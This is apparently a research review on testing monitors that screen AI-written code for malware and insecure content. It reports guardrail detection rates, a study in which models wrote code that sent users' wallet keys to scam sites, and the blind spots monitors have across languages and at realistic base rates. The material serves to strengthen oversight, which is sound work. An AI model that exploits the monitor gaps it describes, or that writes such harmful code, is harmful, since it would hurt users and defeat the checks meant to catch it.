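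The guardrails did worse on a separate part of the test covering code generation, which includes insecure code and biased code, such as a program that treats people unfairly. NVIDIA's Aegis Defensive had the highest average recall, at 56%, and Granite Guardian (5B) had the highest average F1, at 0.640. Half of the examples are harmful, so flagging everything would give an F1 of 0.667, which is higher than any of the 19 guardrails scored. Some of them still separate harmful from harmless code to a degree, but at these recall rates they would miss a large share of insecure code.

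Bhatt and colleagues report better figures for a language model prompted to do a narrower task, judging whether a reply would help someone carry out a cyberattack. Its precision was 94% and its recall was 84%. The requests covered ten categories of attack, such as scanning a network for weak points. The team counted any useful contribution as help, including advice without code, so these figures don't measure malware detection alone.

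### An innocent request with a malicious result

In November 2024, a programmer asked ChatGPT for a script to trade cryptocurrency and lost about $2,500 after running it. The script sent the private key of the programmer's wallet to a scam website. The request was innocent, and the model had presumably learned the site's address from scam pages in its training data.

Chen, Saba and colleagues (2026), in *Scam2Prompt*, tested how common this is. (This is a different team from the Chen and colleagues who studied syntax trees.) Their method works in four steps:

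1. Take a known scam page and extract its visible text.
2. Have a language model write ordinary programming requests that the page could seem to answer.
3. Give the requests to other language models and collect the code.
4. Check each web address in the code with three services that list malicious sites. If any of them flags an address, count the program as malicious.

Of the programs written by four models released in 2024, 4.2% contained a malicious address. The team then gave seven models released in 2025 a set of 1,377 requests that had produced malicious code from all four earlier models. Between 12.9% and 47.3% of these requests led to malicious code, depending on the model. Because the requests were chosen for having produced malicious code before, these rates don't show how often ordinary users would get it.

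The resulting programs gave the team a test set for guardrails. The main one was NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails with Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2, a classifier whose policy covers malware and fraud. The team even added a category for scam websites. The classifier flagged 8 of 3,441 malicious programs, or 0.2%, and assigned all eight to criminal planning. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged none of 3,452, and Llama Guard 3 flagged 291, or 8.4%. (The paper doesn't explain the small difference between the two totals.)

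Adding the request to the code raised Llama Guard 3's detection rate to 15.0%, but OpenAI's tool still flagged only 6 programs. In Kang and colleagues' malware test, with the reply included, the same two products caught 74% and 62% respectively. The harmful examples in that test came from requests that broke a safety rule, whereas the requests in the first test looked harmless. This probably explains much of the difference, although the two tests also covered different kinds of harm.

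The test is also hard because a program that fetches prices from a legitimate website and one that fetches them from a scam site can differ only in the address. A monitor that doesn't know the site can't tell them apart by analysing the code. Some programs contain other warning signs, such as code that sends away a wallet's private key, but the team labelled programs by address alone, so it isn't clear how many do.

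Chen, Saba and colleagues recommend checking every web address in generated code against lists of malicious sites. This check would work much the same way in any programming language, because an address is usually written as the same text in Python, JavaScript or Go. But it would miss sites that nobody has reported. During the study, the models produced addresses of scam sites that were missing from the databases the team started with, and one of those databases later added 62 of them.

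The team also had GPT-4o check its own code by giving it a web search tool and telling it to refuse if any address in the code was unsafe. This reduced the share of requests that led to malicious code from 50.0% to 29.4%.

The team didn't run the guardrails on harmless programs, so none of these results includes a false positive rate. This matters most for Llama Guard 3, because a program that flagged 8.4% of all code at random would have scored the same.

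### Working malware or an explanation of it

Tests of harmful replies often mix requests for working programs, such as "Write a Python keylogger" (a program that records what someone types), with requests for information, such as "explain how keyloggers work". Young and Moody (2026), in *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation*, separated the two in 3,133 prompts from four public collections. Five language models from different companies labelled each prompt by majority vote, identifying 1,618 requests for code and 1,515 for knowledge.

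The share of prompts that ask for code varies widely between collections. All 473 prompts from RMCBench and all 320 selected from MalwareBench ask for code. Only 695 (38%) of the 1,820 selected from CySecBench do, even though the team had already filtered that collection for phrases such as "write" and "create a script".

The mix can make a code monitor look much better than it is. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of harmful explanations but only 40% of working malware. With CySecBench's mix, its overall recall would be:

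0.38 × 40% + 0.62 × 95% ≈ 74%

The same monitor's recall would be 40% on RMCBench's mix. The two scores would differ only because the share of explanations had changed, but someone comparing them might conclude that the monitor had failed on a new dataset.

Mixing explanations of malware with replies that contain working code would also hide failures on unfamiliar programming languages. An explanation of keyloggers is mostly English prose, whatever programming language the attacker plans to use. A monitor could catch nearly all such explanations and still fail to recognise a keylogger written in Rust, and only the replies with working code would reveal that failure.

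The labels seem fairly consistent. On prompts where all five models gave a usable answer, Fleiss' kappa was 0.88 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). It was lower for CySecBench, at 0.78, because more of its prompts are near the boundary. But language models can agree on a wrong label, and Young and Moody didn't compare the labels with human judgements.

The published prompt bank is a limited test for monitors. It contains 1,554 of the code requests but only 388 of the knowledge requests. The 388 all come from a general collection of harmful requests that includes terrorism and insider trading, so a difference in results between the two groups could come from their topics. Young and Moody suggest comparing the 388 with the 129 code requests from the same collection, which reduces this problem.

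The labels also describe requests, not replies. A model asked for a keylogger may refuse, write a broken program or explain the idea in prose, so someone testing an output monitor would have to label the replies as well. Each record lists the prompt's source, category and votes, but has no field for the programming language.

### AI-written code as a distribution shift

Most large vulnerability datasets contain human-written code, so a detector trained on them faces a distribution shift when it checks AI-written code, even in the same language. AI-written code has its own style, which authorship detectors rely on, and it may also have a different mix of flaws. *LLMVul* (Farhad and Dass, 2026) cites a study of 1,000 GitHub repositories in which some types of weakness were more common in commits tagged as AI-assisted.

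Farhad and Dass built a dataset for studying this shift. They scanned about 321,000 commits to popular C and C++ projects and kept the 2.2% with signs of AI involvement, such as a tag naming GitHub Copilot as a co-author. From these they extracted 21,430 functions written between November 2022 and September 2026. Developers had accepted this code into real projects, whereas most earlier datasets contained code generated from researchers' prompts.

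LLMVul can be used to test whether detectors trained on human-written code work on AI-written code, but Farhad and Dass do not run that test. They cite Ding and colleagues' PrimeVul study as earlier work showing that the detectors may fail. That study tested detectors on human-written functions, so its evidence that they fail on better data does not show that they fail on AI-written code.

The dataset's labels would also complicate such a test. The team checked each function with three rule-based methods: Semgrep, a scanner called Flawfinder, and a list of 54 regular expressions. They labelled a function vulnerable if at least two methods flagged it, and safe if none did. This gave 1,540 vulnerable functions and 17,211 safe ones. The other 2,679, which only one method flagged, were left as uncertain.

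Flawfinder looks for calls to functions on a list of risky ones, and the regular expressions also draw on lists of dangerous functions. A detector could therefore score well on LLMVul by learning which function names are on the lists. It could also lose points for finding a real flaw that the rules missed, because the function containing the flaw would be labeled "safe".

Such misses may be common. Farhad and Dass cite another 2026 study of 3,500 pieces of AI-written code, in which six static analysis tools together found only 7.6% of the vulnerabilities that researchers had formally proved. Meta's detector had a recall of 79%, but Meta measured this on tasks built around its own rules. If LLMVul's tools miss a similar share, many of its "safe" functions are vulnerable.

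The two authors also reviewed 100 of the functions labelled vulnerable. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.79, so they judged the functions in similar ways, but this figure doesn't measure how often the tools were right. They didn't review functions labelled safe, so the check couldn't reveal vulnerable functions that the tools missed.

LLMVul is large but not very varied. One project supplied 29% of the functions, and Claude Code wrote or helped write 66% of them, so a detector's score would depend largely on how it handles Claude Code's style. A newer model may write differently. About 90% of the vulnerable functions have one of three labels: unsafe copying into a buffer, writing outside a buffer, or use of a dangerous function. Ordinary Python and JavaScript programs rarely have the first two problems, so even a good result on LLMVul would be weak evidence that a detector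 works on AI-written code in those languages.

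## How should an output monitor be validated?

An output monitor needs a test in each language and framework where people will rely on it, and each test should report missed attacks and false alarms separately. An average across languages can look good even if the monitor works in Python and fails in Rust. The tests also need far more harmless code than most studies use, because nearly everything a monitor checks in practice is harmless.

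Guidance specific to monitors of AI-written code is hard to find, but research on Android malware, intrusion detection and AI capability testing covers most of the same problems.

### Stating the claim

The claim "This monitor detects malicious code" is too vague to test. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks people who test AI models to define in advance what they are measuring, state what the test leaves out, and measure each component separately. The network wrote this guidance for tests of what models can do and excluded tests of safeguards, but the advice applies just as well to monitors.

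A testable claim might be that a monitor flags at least 90% of complete AI replies containing credential-stealing code and at most 0.1% of harmless replies, measured separately for Python with Flask and JavaScript with Express. Leaving out any part makes the claim much weaker. The type of harm matters because a monitor can do well on one type and badly on another, as Llama Guard 3 did.

Testing a monitor on short snippets doesn't show that it works on complete replies, because the model may not receive all of the code in a longer input. Evertz and colleagues reviewed 72 papers on language models and security and found at least one of nine common pitfalls in every paper. One pitfall is cutting off long inputs. About 49% of the vulnerable functions they measured exceed 512 tokens, a common limit for smaller models, and 29% exceed 1,024.

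Another pitfall is an unclear model version. Providers update models under the same name, so a test result applies only to the exact version the team tested.

### How many false alarms can people handle?

The acceptable number of false alarms depends on who reviews them. In *One Detector Fits All*, Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues (2025) tuned a detector of malicious Python packages for two kinds of user. PyPI's maintainers have about 20 minutes a week for this work, so the team aimed for a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.1%. A company checks far fewer packages and may accept an FPR of 10% to catch more attacks.

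These are the results on 37 days of PyPI uploads, with 216 known malicious packages among roughly 92,000:

| FPR limit | False alarms | Attacks caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 81 | 92 (43%) | 53% |
| 1% | 781 | 180 (83%) | 19% |
| 10% | 9,152 | 196 (91%) | 2% |

With a 10% limit on the false positive rate, PyPI's maintainers would get about 247 false alarms a day, which would take more than four hours to review at one minute each. With a 0.1% limit, they would get about two a day, but the detector would miss more than half of the attacks.

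Montaruli and colleagues calculate that the strictest of these settings fits the maintainers' budget because the false alarms take about 15 minutes a week. But maintainers have to review every alert to find out which ones are false, and checking all 173 would take about 33 minutes a week, which is over the budget.

The company used 1,596 package releases during the same 37 days. The threshold that flagged 10% of the harmless packages on PyPI flagged only 46 of these, or 2.9%, which is little more than one a day. So the same threshold can have very different false positive rates on different collections of code, even in one language. (None of the company's packages came under attack in that period, so the detector's recall there is unknown.)

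### When harmful code is rare

Harmful code may be even rarer in the output of an AI coding assistant. Suppose that 1 output in 1,000 is harmful and a monitor catches 90% of the harmful ones. Among 100,000 outputs, it catches 90 of 100. Its precision then depends on how many of the 99,900 harmless outputs it flags:

| FPR | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 90 / 190 = 47% |
| 1% | 999 | 90 / 1,089 = 8% |
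| 10% | 9,990 | 90 / 10,080 = 0.9% |

On a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, the monitor with a 10% false positive rate would have 90% precision. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) lists this mistake, the base-rate fallacy, among ten common pitfalls. The researchers examined 30 papers from leading security conferences and found at least three pitfalls in each.

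The table keeps recall at 90% to isolate the effect of false alarms. Real monitors usually lose recall when someone tunes them to raise fewer false alarms, as Montaruli and colleagues' detector did.

By the same arithmetic, one threshold can be acceptable in one language and useless in another. Suppose the assistant writes 90,000 outputs in Python and 10,000 in Rust, and 1 in 1,000 is harmful in each language. Suppose also that the monitor's recall is 90% in both, but its false positive rate is 0.1% in Python and 10% in Rust.

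| Language | Harmful outputs caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 81 of 90 | 90 | 47% |
| Rust | 9 of 10 | 999 | 0.9% |
| both | 90 of 100 | 1,089 | 8% |

The combined false positive rate of 1.1% is far from the rate for either language, because Rust accounts for 92% of the false alarms but only a tenth of the outputs. Reviewers would find one real attack in every 112 Rust alerts and might reasonably start ignoring those alerts.

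The opposite failure is harder to notice. If the monitor missed every harmful Rust output, its combined recall would still be 81%.

### Splitting the data

Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, set out three rules for testing malware detectors:

1. Every training item must be older than every test item.
2. Harmful and harmless test items must come from the same period. Otherwise a detector can learn to tell old code from new code.
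3. The share of harmful items in the test must match the share in real use.

They applied the rules to DREBIN and MaMaDroid, two well-known detectors of Android malware, using 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016. These are the F1 scores, with the score for flagging every app:

| Test | DREBIN | MaMaDroid | Flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| random split, 10% malware | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.18 |
| trained on 2014, tested on 2015–16, 10% malware | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
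| the same years, but 90% malware | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

The last row shows why the third rule matters. When 90% of the apps are malware, DREBIN scores slightly below a program that flags every app, although both detectors seem excellent even on later apps.

The third rule is hard to follow for output monitors because the share of harmful outputs is usually unknown. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026), which sets out a test plan for Windows malware, deals with a similar problem by fixing a range of ratios of malicious to harmless files before the test, including 1 to 55. Recall and the false positive rate don't depend on the ratio, so a team can measure both and then calculate precision for each ratio. This works only if the harmless test items resemble those in real use.

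*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) points out that random and time-ordered splits measure different things. A random split estimates how well a detector handles more code like that in the collection, while a time-ordered split estimates how well it will handle future code. If the collection lacks reliable dates, no split can estimate performance on future code.

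Following all three rules still isn't enough. In *Beyond the TESSERACT*, Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) tested five Android detectors on two collections that satisfy them. On one collection, the average F1 of one detector, MalScan, in the year after its training data ranged from 0.42 to 0.83, depending on the year. They recommend testing on several time splits and reporting both the average and the spread.

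The source of the apps had an even larger effect. When Chow and colleagues trained DREBIN on apps from Google Play, its F1 was 0.776 on other Google Play apps and 0.265 on apps from other stores. On an even mixture of the two, it was 0.422, which doesn't reflect its performance on either group. They recommend reporting results for each app store separately to show the best and worst cases.

Programming languages and frameworks pose a similar problem to app stores, and reporting results separately for each one is a similar remedy. Public tests of monitors rarely include enough data to do this, and some give no figures by language.

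Projects and families of related attacks need the same care. Pendlebury and colleagues warn that one member of a malware family in the training data may be enough for a detector to recognise many others in the test set.

Holding out languages, projects, families and later dates all at once gives a realistic picture of the worst case, but if the score falls, nobody can tell which change caused it. Separate tests, like those Orel and colleagues ran on AI-written code, are more informative.

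### Harmless code that looks harmful

In its *Whole Product Testing Guidelines* (2018), the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization, an industry body, asks testers to use threats like the ones users face and to measure false alarms on harmless programs. The guidelines cover antivirus products, but an output monitor needs both kinds of test too.

The choice of harmless programs can strongly affect the result. Arp and colleagues combined 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play with 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese app stores, and DREBIN's method caught 96.4% of the malware. When the malicious apps also came from Google Play, it caught 84.6%. One of the five strongest signs of a harmless app was the address play.google.com, so the detector had partly learned to recognise where an app came from.

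Chow and colleagues trained DREBIN on malicious apps from one source and harmless apps from another. Its F1 was 0.899 when the test set used the same source for each class, but fell to 0.082 when they swapped the two sources in the test set.

A test of an output monitor could easily have the same flaw. Suppose a team asks a language model to write malicious Rust programs and takes harmless ones from GitHub. A monitor could then score well just by recognising AI-written code. Harmless programs written by the same model would be a much better comparison.

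The test set should also include programs that do the same things as malware for legitimate reasons. For example, a backup tool reads a user's files and sends them to a server, as a data stealer does. If the only harmless programs in the test are sorting functions and calculators, it won't show whether the monitor can distinguish a backup tool from a data stealer.

*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) measured how such look-alikes affect prompt injection detectors. The best detector, a fine-tuned DeBERTa language model, had an F1 of 0.988 and flagged only 1.2% of ordinary harmless prompts. But it flagged 31% of harmless prompts about security and related topics from public collections, and 48% of the look-alikes the researchers wrote themselves. These are deliberately hard cases, so the rates don't predict how often the detector would raise false alarms in everyday use.

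Shire and Kim then added harmless look-alikes to the training data. False alarms almost disappeared on the look-alikes they had written, but remained common on those from public collections. If one team writes the look-alikes for both training and testing, false alarms may therefore appear to be fixed when they aren't.

The test should also include unclear cases. Arp and colleagues say that testers must not remove items with uncertain labels, because the remaining items no longer represent what the detector will encounter. Researchers often remove them anyway. Pendlebury and colleagues, for example, counted an app as malicious only if at least four antivirus engines flagged it, and left out apps with one to three flags. Chow and colleagues calculate that this cutoff excludes more than 56% of the apps in the source archive that at least one engine had flagged. Labeling the unclear cases takes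 a lot of work, but they belong in the test because a monitor will have to classify similar cases in use.

### Why one score is not enough

A detector's rates of missed attacks and false alarms can change independently on unfamiliar material. Shire and Kim tested two of their detectors on four specialised subjects, with 250 attacks and 250 harmless texts per subject. One detector was DistilBERT, a small language model, and the other used only word and word-pair frequencies.

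| Subject | DistilBERT recall | DistilBERT FPR | Word-based recall | Word-based FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| medicine | 99.9% | 0.2% | 98.8% | 0% |
| law | 99.2% | 25.4% | 96.8% | 25.2% |
| finance | 100% | 1.0% | 99.6% | 1.2% |
| code | 43.5% | 2.9% | 91.6% | 0.4% |

DistilBERT misses more than half of the attacks about code. It catches nearly all of the attacks about law, but it also flags a quarter of the harmless law texts. A lower threshold would catch more of the attacks about code but would raise even more false alarms in law. Neither problem is visible in DistilBERT's F1 over all four subjects, which is 0.889.

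There are two reasons to be cautious about the exact numbers. GPT-4o-mini wrote the attacks, while the harmless texts came from sources such as European Court of Human Rights cases, so the two groups differ in style as well as intent. DistilBERT's false positive rate in law also had a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points across five training runs, so testing only one trained copy could have given a very different result.

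The test used only English prompts and tested detectors of hidden instructions, not of malicious programs, so it doesn't measure how often a code monitor would fail in a new programming language. But it shows that reporting only recall, or only false alarms, could hide a serious failure.

Arp and colleagues also recommend comparing a learned detector with simple methods, including some that don't use learning. On one vulnerability dataset, they found that a plain linear classifier beat the neural network researchers had designed for it. In Shire and Kim's test, the word-based detector caught more than twice as many attacks about code as DistilBERT, with fewer false alarms.

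### Fixing the threshold before the test

If a team chooses a monitor's threshold after seeing the test results, it has partly fitted the monitor to the test. Arp and colleagues class this as data snooping, the use of information that wouldn't be available in practice. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) adds that choosing among saved versions of a model by their test scores causes the same problem.

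The usual remedy is a separate validation set. In the Windows malware plan, the team sets aside the last weeks of the training period for validation and fixes the threshold before using any test data.

At the 10% limit, Montaruli and colleagues' detector flagged 9,152 of 91,608 harmless packages, or 9.99%. A threshold fixed in advance would rarely give a rate so close to the limit, so the team probably set it using the same packages. When they applied that threshold to the company's packages, the rate was 2.9%.

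A threshold fixed in advance can still be a poor one. Shire and Kim trained DeBERTa five times with different random starting points and each time chose the threshold with the best F1 on validation data. The thresholds ranged from 0.01 to 0.904, although the F1 scores were almost the same.

Some detectors have no acceptable threshold. For all three detectors that Shire and Kim trained, every threshold that kept F1 at 0.95 or higher also flagged more than 10% of the public look-alikes. The lowest average rate was about 23%. But a stricter threshold helped several models in the competition on AI-written code.

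A team could set a different threshold for each language, which might solve the Rust problem in the earlier example. The team would need harmless Rust code, which is easy to find, to set the threshold and a separate set to test it. It could then control the false positive rate without any malicious Rust samples, but it wouldn't know how many attacks the monitor misses.

### How many samples are enough?

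A monitor that catches every attack in a small test may still miss many in use. If its true miss rate is *m*, the chance that it misses none of *n* independent samples is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still compatible with a perfect result at 95% confidence:

*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 20 samples this is 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 0.139, or about 14%. The same formula works for false alarms on harmless samples:

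| Samples with no errors | Error rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

For larger samples, dividing 3 by the number of samples gives nearly the same upper limit. One miss in 20 would raise the upper limit from 14% to about 22%.

Collecting enough harmless samples is the bigger problem. To support a claim that the false positive rate in Rust is at most 0.1%, a team needs about 3,000 harmless Rust samples with no false alarms. For its insecure code detector, Meta labelled 50 samples per language, of which perhaps 32 were secure. Even with no false alarms among those 32, the false positive rate in a given language could be as high as 9%.

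The formula also assumes that the samples are independent, and related attacks aren't. Suppose a test has 100 malicious packages from five campaigns, and the monitor always gives the same verdict on every package in a campaign. The test then contains only five independent samples, and a monitor with a perfect score could still miss 45% of new campaigns.

At 100 harmful and 3,000 harmless samples per language, a monitor for eight languages would need 800 harmful samples and 24,000 harmless ones. Testing three frameworks in each language would triple both totals. NAAIMES accepts that evaluators have to balance statistical power against cost. A team with a small budget can still make a well-supported claim about two languages if it doesn't spread its samples across all eight.

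The harmless samples take less work to check than their number suggests, because reviewers can concentrate on the ones the monitor flags. Ladisa and colleagues did this in their live scan of npm and PyPI. A few attacks may go unnoticed among the unflagged samples, but if attacks are rare, the missed ones hardly change the false positive rate.

### Rare languages and artificial samples

For many languages, 100 independent malicious samples may not exist. Bae and Yagemann describe a large set of malicious Go modules, but the set comes from one campaign, so it is closer to a single independent sample.

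A team could translate known attacks into the missing language or have a language model write new ones. Arp and colleagues list artificial data as one way to extend a limited dataset, but warn that it can introduce new biases. Artificial examples may also be too easy to detect. In Shire and Kim's main test, every detector they trained scored higher on examples that GPT-4o-mini had produced from templates than on examples from outside sources. DeBERTa's F1 was 0.997 on the generated examples and 0.983 on the outside ones. Shire and Kim report the two groups separately and treat the outside examples as the main measure.

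Translated samples also leave out attacks that depend on the target language. A Python password stealer rewritten in Rust tests whether the monitor recognises a familiar attack in unfamiliar syntax, but not whether it detects malicious code in a Rust build script, which runs during compilation. The translated program may also not work, so someone has to run it in isolation to check, much as Guo and colleagues did with their generated agent skills.

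Translated samples are better at revealing a monitor's failures than at proving that it works. If a monitor catches 50 attacks in Python but misses most of their working Rust versions, it clearly has a problem with Rust. But even a monitor that catches all the Rust versions might miss attacks that Rust programmers would write.

### Should the test be secret?

Developers can train a model on a public test, deliberately or by accident, which inflates its score. NAAIMES suggests keeping the questions or answers private. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started a testing programme that uses data the models haven't been exposed to, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. The programme starts with models that process both images and text, so it doesn't yet cover code monitors.

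Keeping a test secret makes its mistakes harder to find, so users have to trust whoever runs it. Ding and colleagues could discover BigVul's many wrong labels because the dataset was public.

Shire and Kim published their test with checksums, short codes that reveal any later change to the files. Anyone can check their labels, but future detectors may be trained on the same prompts. Arp and colleagues recommend testing on newer data as well as well-known datasets. This reduces the problem and the older data can stay public, but somebody has to keep collecting and labelling new samples.

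### After the monitor is in use

Validation before release can't cover future attacks, new frameworks or changes in the AI system that writes the code. There are also few established methods for checking deployed systems. *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports that practitioners repeatedly asked for guidance on this. The report, written for NIST and based on three workshops and a literature review, lists gaps and open questions but no finished procedure.

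A monitor needs a new test whenever developers retrain it or change its underlying language model. The extended version of the Android study, *TESSERACT* (2024), found that detectors may perform inconsistently over time even with retraining.

False alarms are fairly easy to track by language, since reviewers examine the alerts anyway. Missed attacks are much harder to find. In the earlier example with a false positive rate of 0.1%, the monitor passes 99,810 of the 100,000 outputs, including 10 harmful ones. Someone who reviews 1,000 passed outputs at random has about a 90% chance of finding none of the 10.

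Other evidence of misses has to come from outside the monitor's alerts, such as the news reports that revealed what Ladisa and colleagues' models had missed. Regular tests on known malware, like Datadog's for GuardDog, can't show that a detector is missing a new kind of attack. Measuring how much code differs from the training data may give some warning, but it predicts individual errors poorly.

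### Languages the monitor doesn't support

A monitor shouldn't report code as safe when it couldn't check it. Datta and colleagues encountered this problem when Meta's detector found no insecure code in replies that contained only English text. A separate verdict such as "not checked" would avoid the confusion and fit NAAIMES's advice to state what an evaluation leaves out.

Users still have to decide what to do with code in unsupported languages. Blocking all of it would give a 100% false positive rate in those languages. Sending it to human reviewers may be practical only if there is little of it. If 2% of 100,000 outputs were in unsupported languages, reviewers would have to check 2,000 outputs, compared with 190 alerts from the monitor in the example above. Letting the code through takes the least work but leaves it unchecked.

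Some checks can still help in almost any language, such as comparing web addresses with lists of known malicious sites.

Malicious code in a reply may be in a language other than the reply's main one. For example, a Python program can contain a shell command. A monitor that supports only Python should mark that command as unchecked, even if it finds nothing wrong with the surrounding Python.
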